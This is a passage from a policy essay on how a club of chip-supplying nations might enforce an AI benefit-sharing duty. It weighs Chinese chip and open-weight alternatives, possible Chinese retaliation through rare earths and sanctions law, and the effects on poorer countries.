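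Huawei's 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with roughly 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's GB300. To match 100,000 GB300s, Kazakhstan would need about 320,000 of the Huawei chips, more than a fifth of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. China would have to take those chips from its own developers.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips and performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system performs about 180 quadrillion but uses roughly a quarter of the electricity. A country with cheap power might accept the higher electricity use, but Huawei's approach also needs more chips and memory, which are scarce.

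American pressure also makes Huawei's chips risky to buy. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of them for a national AI project, and the government withdrew the announcement within about a day. The Commerce Department had just warned that using some Huawei chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

China could still supply 50,000 chips to one foreign developer or friendly government without much harm to its own industry. A club trying to withhold chips from one particular outsider should worry more about such a deal than about Huawei's share of the world market.

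### Models anyone can download

China can offer ordinary users a much better substitute in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ahead of other open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

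How much those months matter depends on who is using the model. A hospital in Togo that wants help with patient records can manage well with a slightly older model, especially a free one. A developer trying to win the race gains little from a rival's published model that is already behind. Open weights therefore give potential recipients a real alternative to the club, but they don't replace the chips the developer needs.

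According to RUSI, Kazakhstan's two flagship models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that the American company Meta published. Because the weights have already been downloaded, neither Washington nor Meta could easily withdraw them. But Kazakhstan still needs chips to run the models, and a developer can stop publishing its newer ones.

Open weights also make a charge on sales harder to apply. If a bank in a member state runs a free Chinese model on its own machines, there is no sale to charge. This is a limited problem, because a developer that gives its best model away is unlikely to earn a windfall from it. A developer that publishes last year's model and keeps this year's for itself is a bigger concern. It might ask for credit for the free model, and the club would then have to value something with no price. It would be simpler to give no credit for published models and let the profit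 threshold protect developers that really do give their work away.

China's free models depend partly on American chips. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres. A club that cut off Moonshot's rented compute would weaken a competitor to its own developers, but it would also slow the supply of free models to poor countries, which the sharing duty is meant to help.

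### Do controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American chip controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but the argument is serious. Before the controls, a company such as Alibaba had little reason to buy Huawei's worse chips or adapt its software to them. The controls left such companies with no better option, and as customers they now help Huawei find and fix problems.

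China wanted its own chip industry before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, so the controls could only speed up an existing programme.

American chip restrictions also still hurt Chinese AI labs. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese lab, had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a successful run and gone back to Nvidia for training. Moonshot's forecast and the requests to buy millions of Nvidia chips for China suggest that American chips were still very valuable in China more than a year later. Spending has not yet ended Huawei's memory shortage.

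Both sides are probably right, but about different years. The controls deprive China of a lot of computing power now, and they bring forward the date when it no longer needs American chips. Once China has good chips to spare, the largest share an outsider would accept falls towards the 12.5% in the earlier example. A club that relied on chips would have to secure its commitments before then.

A sharing condition should encourage self-sufficiency less than a ban does, because a Chinese company that signs gets the better chip and has no commercial reason to buy Huawei's. But Beijing may not let it sign, even on good terms, if it cares more about independence than about next year's models. In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that the United States allowed them to have.

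### How might a rival retaliate?

China's strongest leverage is probably its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, cars and chipmaking equipment. China refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production for lack of magnets.

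In October China went further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The rules nearly copied the American foreign direct product rules. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended its new rules for a year. If a sharing club put a condition on chip licences, China could respond with a condition on magnet licences that required buyers to ignore the club.

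China can also pressure a single member. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, citing concerns about its management. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its simple chips for cars. Carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

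China could also ban purchases, as it did in 2023 when it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron after a security review. The Dutch company ASML would have more to lose, since China accounted for about €10 billion of its sales in 2024, more than a third of the total. That figure is sales rather than profit, but it is still many times the $560 million a year that the Netherlands might receive from a worldwide split.

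Finally, China can punish firms for obeying the club. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids companies and individuals to carry out discriminatory measures that foreign countries impose on Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Suppose the club told a data centre company in Singapore to stop renting chips to a Chinese developer that hadn't signed. The company would lose its chip supply if it refused, but could be sued in China if it complied.

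The EU's experience suggests that such laws work only when the country behind them has the more valuable market. Since 1996, a similar EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they depended on American customers and banks. Whether a data centre company could ignore a Chinese judgment would likewise depend on how much of its revenue came from China.

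A charge on AI sales would expose companies to less retaliation than refusing chips or compute, because the developer would pay a tax office and no supplier would have to turn away a Chinese customer. China could still retaliate against the members, so they would need to agree beforehand to help any member it targeted. They could hold shared stocks of magnets, for example, or compensate a member for lost exports. But if the compensation came out of the sharing fund, poor countries would end up paying for the club's trade war.

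### Conditions made in poorer countries' name

The people a sharing duty is meant to help may not want it enforced this way. Rich countries would be restricting trade on their behalf, perhaps without asking them, and some of the harm would fall on them. An African start-up might wait months for a chip licence because its government's paperwork was incomplete. A local data centre might lose its best customer, or a country might be unable to buy from anyone until it chose a side. This harm would be immediate, while the payments depend on a windfall that may never happen.

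Some people already object to the arrangements on similar grounds. In the Philippines, Indigenous communities and campaigners have formed a network against Pax Silica with the message "We must prioritize the people, not foreign profits" (Rodriguez, 2026, *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica*). A senior American official has had to respond to suggestions that a planned industrial hub could weaken the country's jurisdiction over its territory (Seth, 2026, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*).

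China already has an answer for governments with such worries. In a position paper for a United Nations meeting in July, it wrote that countries have a right "to independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. Endorsing this principle requires little of China, and it sounds much more respectful than the draft American letter.

The objection doesn't defeat every access condition. Making a developer worth trillions of dollars pay tax on its sales in Germany, for example, doesn't coerce Togo. The objection is much stronger against a club that refuses chips to whole countries or treats WAICO membership as disloyalty.

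One reply is to exempt poorer countries. They would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause schedule anyway, so they need an exemption only from the licensing and the checks. But if the club exempted whole countries, a developer could put its data centre in one of them. The Montreal Protocol handled a similar problem by giving developing countries a ten-year delay only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. An AI club could similarly let anyone in a poorer country buy chips without a licence, up to a limit of 10,000 per corporate group. This would exempt almost every local business and still cover a frontier developer that moved there.

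Payments to poorer countries from the proceeds would be small compared with what those countries could lose. In the earlier example, splitting the proceeds worldwide gave each person $31 a year, while a year's moderate use of a leading model cost about $216 at early-2025 prices. If the club's restrictions cut off a country's access to such models, the payments would make up for the loss only if fewer than about 14% of its people used one. If the poorer half of the world received all the money, the figure would be about 29%. AI prices have probably fallen since, so the payments would cover a larger share of people, but the money might still arrive ten years after the loss.

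The club should therefore pay something before any windfall exists. The Montreal Protocol's fund, which helped bring India and China into the treaty, is a good precedent. A modest sum for computing centres and training would also let the club compete with what WAICO is offering now. Members would have to fund this from their own budgets, which would be a fair test of whether they intend to share or only want others to.

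Giving recipient countries votes would address the complaint that nobody consulted them. The Montreal fund's executive committee is a usable model. It has seven developing countries and seven others, and if they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. Under the same rule, either the recipients or the countries that pay could block a spending plan.

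Chip-supplying governments might accept that system for spending money, but would be unlikely to accept it for their export licences. Recipients would also disagree about when to cut off a developer. A country whose schools ran on the developer's models might prefer to excuse a missed payment, while one that relied on the fund would want the money. The club could let recipients vote on whether to delay a cut-off, for perhaps 60 days at a time, and leave the final decision to the suppliers. That would give recipients some protection against sudden losses without letting a friendly government shield a defaulter for years.
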